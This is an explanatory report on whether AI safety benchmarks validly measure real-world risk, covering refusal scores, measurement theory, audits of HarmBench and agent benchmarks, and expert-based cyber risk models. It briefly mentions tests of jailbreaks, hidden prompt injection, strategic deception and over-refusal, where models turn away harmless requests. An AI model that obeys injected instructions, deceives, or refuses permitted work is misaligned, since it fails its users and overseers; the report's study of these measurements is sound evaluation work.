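# How safety metrics for AI systems are checked against real-world risk, and who must justify them

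## What would make a safety metric valid?

A safety metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a number or a grade. Many metrics come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers look at benchmark scores when deciding whether to release a model, and buyers and regulators look at them too. Part of the appeal of these scores is that they are available before any harm occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes a dilemma for policymakers. AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so both acting early and waiting can go badly.

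Validity, a term from educational and psychological testing, describes how useful a score is for its intended purpose. A score has construct validity to the degree that it reflects the attribute the testers want to measure (the construct) and not something else. It has predictive validity to the degree that it forecasts an outcome outside the test.

If a language model refuses 380 of the 400 harmful requests in a benchmark, its refusal rate is 95%. This result shows only how that version of the model responded to those prompts, as judged by that grading rule. Concluding that the model is safe, or that releasing it would do little damage, requires several further inferences.

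### From test items to harm

The argument goes from the test items to a score, then to an attribute of the model, its behaviour in use, a harmful event, and the severity of that event. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold.

Even scoring involves choices about what counts as a refusal. On HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, two language models grade each answer on a five-point rubric, and the leaderboard averages their grades. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) instead counted an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it full marks. That rule produced a pass rate of 67% on HarmBench, one of the leaderboard's datasets, and a more lenient cut-off could only have raised the rate for the same answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, reports that scores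 also change with the wording of prompts, the random seed and the version of the grader.

Suppose the scoring is sound. People usually take the 95% to mean that the model tends to refuse harmful requests, but other explanations fit the same answers. The model may refuse anything containing an alarming word, including a toxicologist's question, or the test items may have been in its training data. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, compares the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is both green and "grue", a made-up predicate that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things first examined after it. Both descriptions fit every emerald seen so far, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses requests phrased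 like the ones in public test sets" may both fit all 400 items but predict different responses to the next request a real user types. Adding more items from the same source doesn't help tell which description is right.

A model can have the tendency a test measures and still behave differently in use. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed test isolated, single-turn exchanges, whereas users argue, rephrase and come back the next day. If each attempt to get around a model's safeguards had an independent 5% chance of success, a person who tried twenty phrasings would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but a failure rate per request differs from a failure rate per determined user. Evidence that test results carry over to real use is weak for other behaviours as well. In *Assessing the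 Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication on whether their findings would carry over to real deployment, and gave none a high rating. They also suspect that a high rating may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, since nobody could responsibly run a sufficiently realistic test.

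Compliance with a harmful request is not yet a harmful event. The answer may be wrong, or the person asking may be a novelist. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that a test showing a model can supply some piece of information doesn't reveal how easily people could find it elsewhere. How often people make the request matters too. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

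calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of such requests in real use

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 95.1% of the hateful or toxic requests on one benchmark, and such content made up 0.14% of the conversations, so the expected exposure is about 7 failures per 100,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of the requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of the conversations, so the expected exposure is about 9 per 1,000. (The published table gives 1.2 per 1,000 for that category, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) The failure rates differ by a factor of three, but the expected exposures differ by a factor of about 130. The correction suits harms that ordinary users encounter by accident. It is much less informative about a rare attacker, because the average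 user's habits are irrelevant to that risk.

A valid safety metric would also reflect how severe the failures are. Our model would score 95% whether the 20 requests it complied with were for insults or for a nerve agent. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues add that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, because nobody has shown that the scale is proportional to anything outside the test.

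Good evidence for every step would still leave a gap if the steps don't meet. Reynolds writes this as

$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, $Warr$ means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient for the intended use, and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference that runs through both in turn. Imagine one study showing that a bare model refuses typed requests, and another showing that a product built on it, with a search tool and human moderators, draws few complaints. Both may be sound. But unless someone has checked that higher refusal scores go with fewer complaints, the product study bypasses the benchmark and lends it no support. Reynolds's remedy is clerical: at each join, write down the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period, and see whether they match.

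### Kane and Borsboom on what validity is

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, treats validity as a property of an argument. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he holds that testers validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. On this view, a benchmark can be called valid only for a stated interpretation or use. The 95% refusal score might be good enough for detecting that a new version refuses less than the last one, but not nearly good enough for deciding whether to release a model. More ambitious claims need more support, and evidence for an interpretation doesn't automatically justify a use based on it. Kane also considers the consequences of using a score. If a release rule based on refusals led developers to build models that turn away nurses asking about overdoses, that would count against the rule even if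 the score measured refusal perfectly.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides a validity argument into four inferences: scoring, generalisation from the score to performance across the test setting, extrapolation to the real world, and implications for a decision. The chain from items to harm follows the same idea but extends the last part, because in safety real-world behaviour is unusually far removed from the outcome people care about.

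The psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks this makes validity far too complicated. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They distinguish validity from validation, which is the activity of gathering evidence to try to establish it. A test can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. Height and weight, for example, correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but weighing people does not measure their height. The example comes from Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which contains an earlier version of the argument.

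Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that a language model can meet these conditions for broad attributes such as reasoning. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and research into models' internal workings has so far mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours. Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to test results, and a test is valid if its scores show those relations. Borsboom had already objected that psychology's networks are too loose to single out any one construct, because many things besides intelligence increase with general knowledge and decrease with criminal behaviour. Freiesleben replies that much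 richer networks are feasible for language models, because researchers can run one model through any number of tests, which they can't do with a person.

Refusal looks like an easier case than reasoning because, as Stewart and colleagues note, an identifiable training process instils it. It could therefore at least be a real tendency that drives the answers. Benchmark audits can test whether a single tendency lies behind a given refusal score.

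For a decision about release, Kane's account seems more useful, since the decision is a use of the score and most of the chain lies beyond the attribute. An insurer could rely on a score that forecast claims, whatever it measured. But Borsboom's causal condition still matters because developers train models with the tests in view. Weight predicts height fairly well, but it would predict height less well if people were paid to gain weight. Similarly, a refusal score that was merely correlated with safe behaviour could stop predicting it once developers started working to raise the score.

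### What each kind of evidence can test

Measurement researchers have many names for kinds of validity. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) lists seven. Most of them are better understood as kinds of evidence, and for the refusal score the main ones line up with the chain like this:

| Evidence | What a tester would check | Step it tests |
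|---|---|---|
| Grading checks | Whether different graders, human or automated, agree on what is a refusal | Items to score |
| Test content | Whether the requests cover the harms at issue, in the forms people use | Score to attribute |
| Internal structure | Whether the pattern of passes and failures fits a single tendency | Score to attribute |
| Agreement with related measures | Whether the score tracks other refusal tests, and doesn't simply track something else such as general knowledge | Score to attribute |
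| Prediction of outside outcomes | Whether higher-scoring models comply less in real use, or feature in fewer incidents | Attribute to use; with incident data, use to harm |

Three of the five rows bear on the same step. A benchmark could do well on all three and its users would still know nothing about deployment. Testers in other fields gather separate evidence for the later steps. For example, *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who run simulation-based training, counts the authenticity of the test setting as evidence that a score reflects real-life performance. For AI, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the predictive question as whether the score predicts performance in deployment.

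Nobody can answer that question by experiment for a mass-casualty attack, so for rare harms the last steps of the chain have to rest on an explicit account of how the harm would happen.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a source of possible harm, and harm is the damage itself. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity, a definition that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A risk model sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm. Touzet and colleagues require it to estimate likelihood and severity as well, though the estimates may be qualitative.

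*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to completion, and the size of the resulting harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI, criminals attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The resulting $1 million a year is the baseline risk. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $500,000 a year, bringing the total risk to $1.5 million. The improvement in what the criminals can do is called uplift, and it could also lead to more attempts or larger losses per success.

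A government deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention wants the total, while a developer deciding whether to release the model mostly wants the amount the model adds. That amount depends on the baseline. Murray and colleagues use attackers with little or no AI as the baseline. A developer whose competitors already offer similar models might instead compare against a world that contains those models, and would get a smaller number from the same facts.

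The 95% refusal rate bears on only one of the three terms, how much help an attacker can extract, and even there it is incomplete without a measure of how useful that help is. A model too weak to give usable advice on nerve agents could refuse nothing and add almost no risk of that kind, while a very capable model could refuse 99% of requests and still add considerable risk.

### Capability thresholds

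The leading AI companies have organised their safety policies around capability. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. These frameworks centre on if-then commitments. The developer names a capability, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, picks tests for it and sets a threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards.

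These tests measure a hazard, as the term is used above. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes model capabilities as hazards, and compares developers' capability assessments to safety engineers' hazard analysis. Touzet and colleagues say that a capability score is an input to a risk model rather than its output. The score contains no information about who would misuse the model, against which targets or by what route.

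Capability testing is still useful because developers can do it before release, when there are no incidents to count. A low score can also support a conclusion about risk while relying little on the rest of the chain, because if skilled testers pushing a model as hard as they can can't get it to do a task, an attacker can't either. A high score shows that the hazard is present but not how large the risk is. That may be reason enough to add safeguards, but it doesn't show how strong they need to be. Murray and colleagues raise a difficulty that affects low scores too, which is that one capability may fall below the level of concern when developers test it alone but exceed it in combination with another.

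## Do safety benchmarks measure the attribute they name?

Researchers can check the early steps of the argument, from test items to a score and from the score to an attribute, without waiting for real-world harm. They need only the test items and a set of models to test. Results so far are poor for broad labels such as "safety" or "harmlessness" and rather better for narrow ones.

### What benchmark authors document

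In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers examine 445 conference articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. That leaves about 41% of the articles with a broadly shared definition. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Two teams that define harmlessness differently can both write good tests and still rank the same models differently.

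Just over half the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were generous about what counted. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even when the construct is clear, small differences in scores can be due to chance. On a 400-item test, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points from the choice of items alone, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

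These percentages are rough, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers, which leaves out many of the tests developers write for themselves.

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how familiar the risks are. They put 170 in the most familiar group, where the testers know both the risk and what triggers it. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Another 33 look for new forms of problems that people already anticipate. Five test for failures that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for problems nobody had foreseen. A benchmark of known jailbreaks may measure resistance to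 those jailbreaks very well, but its users can mistake the result for a measure of safety in general. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks are explicit about what they leave out.

### Whether tests with the same label agree

If two benchmarks both measure refusal, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Their rankings should also be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a test of something else, such as reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the attribute each is said to measure and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. They then compared the rankings using Spearman correlations, which range from 1 (identical order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed).

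Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative.

Agreement between benchmarks depended more on how they were scored than on their labels. Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared label and a shared answer format each contributed to agreement among benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension. Format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the benchmark, its weight rose to 0.526 and the label contributed nothing. Similarly, in bias tests, a benchmark's gender-bias score tended to resemble its own race-bias score more than another benchmark's gender-bias score.

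In a typical item from BBQ, a widely used bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it misread the passage. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so those reports may contain little evidence about bias.

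The evidence supported some benchmarks' labels. Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on them, as expected if both tests work. OR-Bench agreed far more with other over-refusal tests than with any group of capability tests.

Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that any of them is at fault. Desai and colleagues point out that safety attributes may have several parts, and that two tests can measure different parts properly. Either way, for someone choosing a model, a good score on one refusal benchmark is weak evidence about how the model would do on another.

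### Taking one refusal score apart

In October 2026 Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse underlies the refusal scores on HELM Safety. Four of the leaderboard's five datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. On three of these four, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, with almost every model passing almost every item. These three datasets are too saturated to distinguish between the models on the leaderboard, so they can't show which attribute the models differ in.

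That left HarmBench, with 81 models and 398 usable items. If some models do badly on one group of items, those items may depend on a separate attribute, or they may simply be harder. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can help distinguish these explanations. In a common version, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

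Here $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models with stronger and weaker tendencies. A model whose tendency equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If its tendency is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time when $a_j$ is 1 and 88% of the time when $a_j$ is 2.

This formula gives each model a single number. If several attributes matter, each model needs several numbers, and the exponent becomes a sum over the attributes:

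$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})}}$$

Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the passes and failures, fitted both kinds of formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with five different splits of the data. They measured error with log-loss, the average of $-\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the probability the formula assigned to the actual result. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

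The best single-attribute version, which also allowed each item a minimum pass rate, had an error of 0.322. A version with three attributes had an error of 0.258 and did better in all five splits. These errors correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 72% and 77% for the true result. The three attributes matched HarmBench's three types of prompt: 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Dividing the items into seven subject areas instead gave almost the same error, 0.255, so the data rule out a single attribute but don't show how many there are.

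The improvement is consistent but not enormous. Always guessing HarmBench's overall pass rate of 67% would give an error of about 0.63, so one attribute combined with item difficulty already predicts a good deal.

Much of the remaining problem seems to come from the copyright requests. Estimated tendencies on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but those on copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that has never seen a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, however willing it is. When they repeated the comparison without the copyright items, assuming one attribute gave an error of 0.293 and assuming two gave 0.278. Two attributes still gave a lower error in every split, but by a much smaller margin. A HarmBench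 score without the copyright items would therefore come fairly close to measuring one tendency.

The same audit checked for differences between developers. If a single tendency to refuse explains the answers, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency and compared the developers' odds of passing each item within each band. They set the threshold for flagging a difference by simulating 5,000 datasets in which developer had no effect. They flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they estimated a separate tendency for each type of prompt and matched models on that, only one flag remained.

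One explanation is that the combined score created the differences. If two models have the same total but one does better on copyright, it must do worse on something else, and the check will flag items of both kinds. However, the separate tendencies are estimated from the same items being tested. If Anthropic's models really were better at refusing contextual requests, their estimates for those requests would be higher, and the check would no longer show the difference. So the drop from 13 flags to one doesn't show that the developers' models behave alike. The groups are also small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from one company share much of their training.

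All of these results concern HELM Safety's version of HarmBench, in which two language models grade the answers. Stewart and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader. The pattern could be different with that grader, given how much scoring format mattered in Desai and colleagues' data.

### Capability under a safety label

A benchmark could measure a single attribute cleanly and still measure the wrong one. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety scores mostly measure a model's general capability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated it with scores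 on safety benchmarks, reversing the scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
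| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three parts) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

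A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be valid. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which is useful to users whatever the cause. But the correlation undermines the inference that a higher score reflects better safety work. A higher score also doesn't show whether the model has become safer overall, since the same increase in capability brings more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests.

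Ren and colleagues consider WMDP unlikely to be used for safetywashing because making a model more capable lowers its score. They are right about the incentives, but a correlation of −0.88 ties the score to capability as closely as 0.88 would. For this reason, Desai and colleagues count strong negative correlations against a test's distinctness. In that set of models, WMDP largely measured general knowledge, with more knowledgeable models scoring lower. That may be acceptable in a test of hazardous knowledge.

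Later studies support part of the finding. In Desai and colleagues' larger set of models, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The general pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. But *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools when they have the opportunity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a popular ranking of general quality. Tests of what a model knows seem more likely to track capability than tests of what it does. Ren and colleagues also noticed this, but warned against relying on the distinction without checking each benchmark.

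Capability can also distort a safety score in the other direction, by making a weak model look safe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a smartphone for their user. Its benchmark, PhoneSafety, consists of 700 moments at which the next tap matters. In one, the user has asked for a song, but playing it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user and the unsafe one is to pay. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant avoids paying without showing good judgement.

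The agent AutoGLM 9B avoided harm in 90.5% of cases. It took the safe action in 19.0% and did nothing useful in 71.5%. Tang and colleagues also tested several agents on 200 of the cases without screenshots. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% on average, while failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. If only unsafe actions were counted, removing the screenshots would look like a safety improvement.

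Across eight agents, general phone-use ability correlated at 0.906 with doing anything relevant, but at only 0.239 with choosing the safe action once an agent did something relevant. The high correlation is fairly convincing, but eight agents are far too few to estimate the low one precisely, so ability and safe choice could still be strongly related.

### Benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. Of these benchmarks, 24 report safety without measuring useful work, which exposes them to the problem that PhoneSafety demonstrates. Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the resulting rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random rankings would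 agree at least that well 94% of the time.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger audit of up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks for its user. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo.

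The simplest problem was in R-Judge's headline metric, known as F1. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a program ignores the records and always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If a share $p$ of the records is unsafe, then a share $p$ of its labels is correct, so its precision is $p$. Therefore

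$$F_1=\frac{2\times p\times 1}{p+1}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On a benchmark with 90% unsafe records, the same program would score 0.947. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising that a safe record is safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is a simple remedy and gives the program 0.5.

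Whether a safety benchmark tracks capability, the question Ren and colleagues asked, also depends on the metric. On R-Judge, models' F1 scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, although both metrics were calculated from the same models' answers to the same records.

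Wang and colleagues then compared rankings. Across their first seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64. This suggested a plausible trade-off, that models which decline harmful tasks also see danger in harmless records. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave correlations of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. The 18-model correlation isn't very stable either, since leaving out a single developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. Many findings about safety benchmarks rest on a dozen models or fewer, which is a good reason to treat them as tentative.

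Even without a trade-off, the benchmarks ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models (0.89) but the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it labeled 96% of the safe records unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so its score alone can't show whether the model declined the tasks or was too weak to finish them.

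AgentHarm scores did correlate with scores on a separate set of jailbreak prompts, at 0.72 after adjusting for differences in knowledge. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but a correlation is expected because both tests are meant to measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. InjecAgent and R-Judge showed no clear relation to the jailbreak results, which doesn't count against them because they test other things.

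### What a mixed score can still do

Defenders of overall scores can reply that a useful number doesn't have to measure one thing. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up ratings of five signs, including pulse and muscle tone. The total can be useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

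The weights in a composite score have to suit the decision it informs, but HarmBench's weights follow from how many prompts of each kind the dataset contains. Copyright accounts for 100 of the 398 items, and chemical and biological harm for 56. Suppose one model reproduces every copyrighted text but refuses everything else, while another helps with every chemical and biological request but refuses everything else. Scored by the share of prompts refused, the first would get 75% and the second 86%. A ranking by total score would therefore place the second model as safer, which is the wrong order for almost any decision about public safety.

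Better weights could reflect how severe each harm is or, as Yu and colleagues propose, how common each kind of request is. The total would then reflect a stated judgement about what matters, which critics could dispute. But it still wouldn't show whether a model is safer in any one area, such as biological weapons. Averaging in saturated datasets, on which all the models score nearly the same, also shrinks the visible differences on the one dataset that still separates them.

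A score that mixes several attributes may be good enough for rough screening. A model that passes 40% of HarmBench is probably worse at refusing than one that passes 90%, whatever the exact mixture. But when models are only a few points apart, their ranking depends heavily on the mixture and on chance.

Narrower claims hold up better under these audits. A developer can report the share of HarmBench's direct requests that a model refused, as judged by a named grader, and report contextual and copyright requests separately. Including an over-refusal score shows whether the model achieves its refusal score by refusing indiscriminately. For agents, safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to act can be counted separately so that incompetence isn't mistaken for caution.

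## How is a benchmark score turned into an estimate of harm?

Even a narrow, well-built test only counts the tasks a model passes, whereas a decision about release concerns attacks, injuries or money lost. Almost no records link the two for AI, so researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use expert judgement instead. They divide an attack into steps, show specialists a task that a model can do, and ask how likely each step would be to succeed with such a model's help. They then combine the answers to estimate annual losses in dollars.

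Murray and colleagues published the six-step method in December 2025. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybercrime is a comparatively easy place to start because criminals already use AI and most of the damage can be measured in money.

### Breaking an attack into factors

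The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues define each one by its attacker, target and method. They rank attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateurs to the most capable states. Their categories allow 560 combinations, too many to model, so they kept scenarios that are realistic, have happened often and seem likely to change with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. These criteria favour familiar crimes and leave out attacks that only become possible because of AI, since those have no track record. The researchers accepted this omission because they expected such attacks to be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

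The second step splits the risk in each scenario into four factors:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from each success. Estimating $N$ and $A$ separately is useful because AI could attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

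An attempt succeeds only if every necessary part of it does. Murray and colleagues take the parts from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, running malicious code and moving from one machine to the next. If $s_i$ means that tactic $i$ succeeds, then

$$P = P(s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1)\times\dots\times P(s_n\mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1})$$

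where the vertical bar means "given that". The conditions matter because the attackers who reach a late stage aren't a random sample of those who started. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed 80% of the time at each of two tactics, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. Each tactic then succeeds 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But most of the attackers who get past the first tactic are skilled, so 68% of them get past the second as well, and the true figure is 34%. In practice the experts estimate each tactic for attackers who have completed the one before. This comes to the same thing as long as nobody reaches a stage without completing all the earlier ones.

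Some tactics succeed in more than one way. An attacker who can try two independent techniques, with 30% and 40% chances of success, gets through 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4). The figure is lower if trying one technique rules out the other.

Analysts must judge how finely to divide an attack. A small, concrete step is easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But a detailed list of steps will leave out some routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall estimate, and two experts may imagine different routes while answering the same question. Errors also compound across steps, so an expert who puts each of ten probabilities 10% too low gets a product about 65% too low.

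In the third step, the researchers estimate all four factors for attackers who get no significant help from AI. They draw on police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, and a specialist reviews each scenario. Much of this data covers the last two or three years, when some attackers already had chatbots. Murray and colleagues argue that those chatbots were too weak to matter much, since in May 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved only 12.5% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark. The lack of evidence on how often attacks succeed is a bigger problem, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often conceal attacks.

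### Asking experts what a benchmark task implies

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because trials that compare people working with and without AI, though they would be more informative, are expensive and produce results for a model that developers may soon replace. They looked for benchmarks that the best models were still far from completing, that other researchers accept, and whose tasks are realistic, resemble parts of an attack, and can be ranked by difficulty. They excluded benchmarks on which another AI model grades the answers, which seems wise given how much the use of an AI grader affected agreement between safety benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' data.

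The researchers examined about 24 cyber benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. Each task lists the time the fastest human team took, which serves as a measure of difficulty. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities for which companies paid rewards, and a model must detect, exploit or patch them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, combined the rankings, and had a specialist check part of the result.

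Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money), which several of the nine scenarios depend on. For the parts of those scenarios that involve it, the experts have to guess how persuasive a model is from how well it hacks.

The fifth step links the score to harm. Experts take a benchmark task and suppose that it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. They estimate a factor, such as the probability that a crime group with full use of that model could develop a certain type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, so anyone can use a new model's score to find the corresponding estimate without asking the experts again.

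The procedure is a form of expert elicitation called the IDEA protocol. For each question, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and reasons in a moderated meeting, then revise their estimates privately, without having to agree. One of the ransomware scenarios has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert makes 50 estimates in each of two rounds. To reduce the work, the researchers skip any probability that is already at least 85% without AI.

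The curve depends on the assumption that a model able to solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. Real models don't pass tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so their positions on the curve are approximate.

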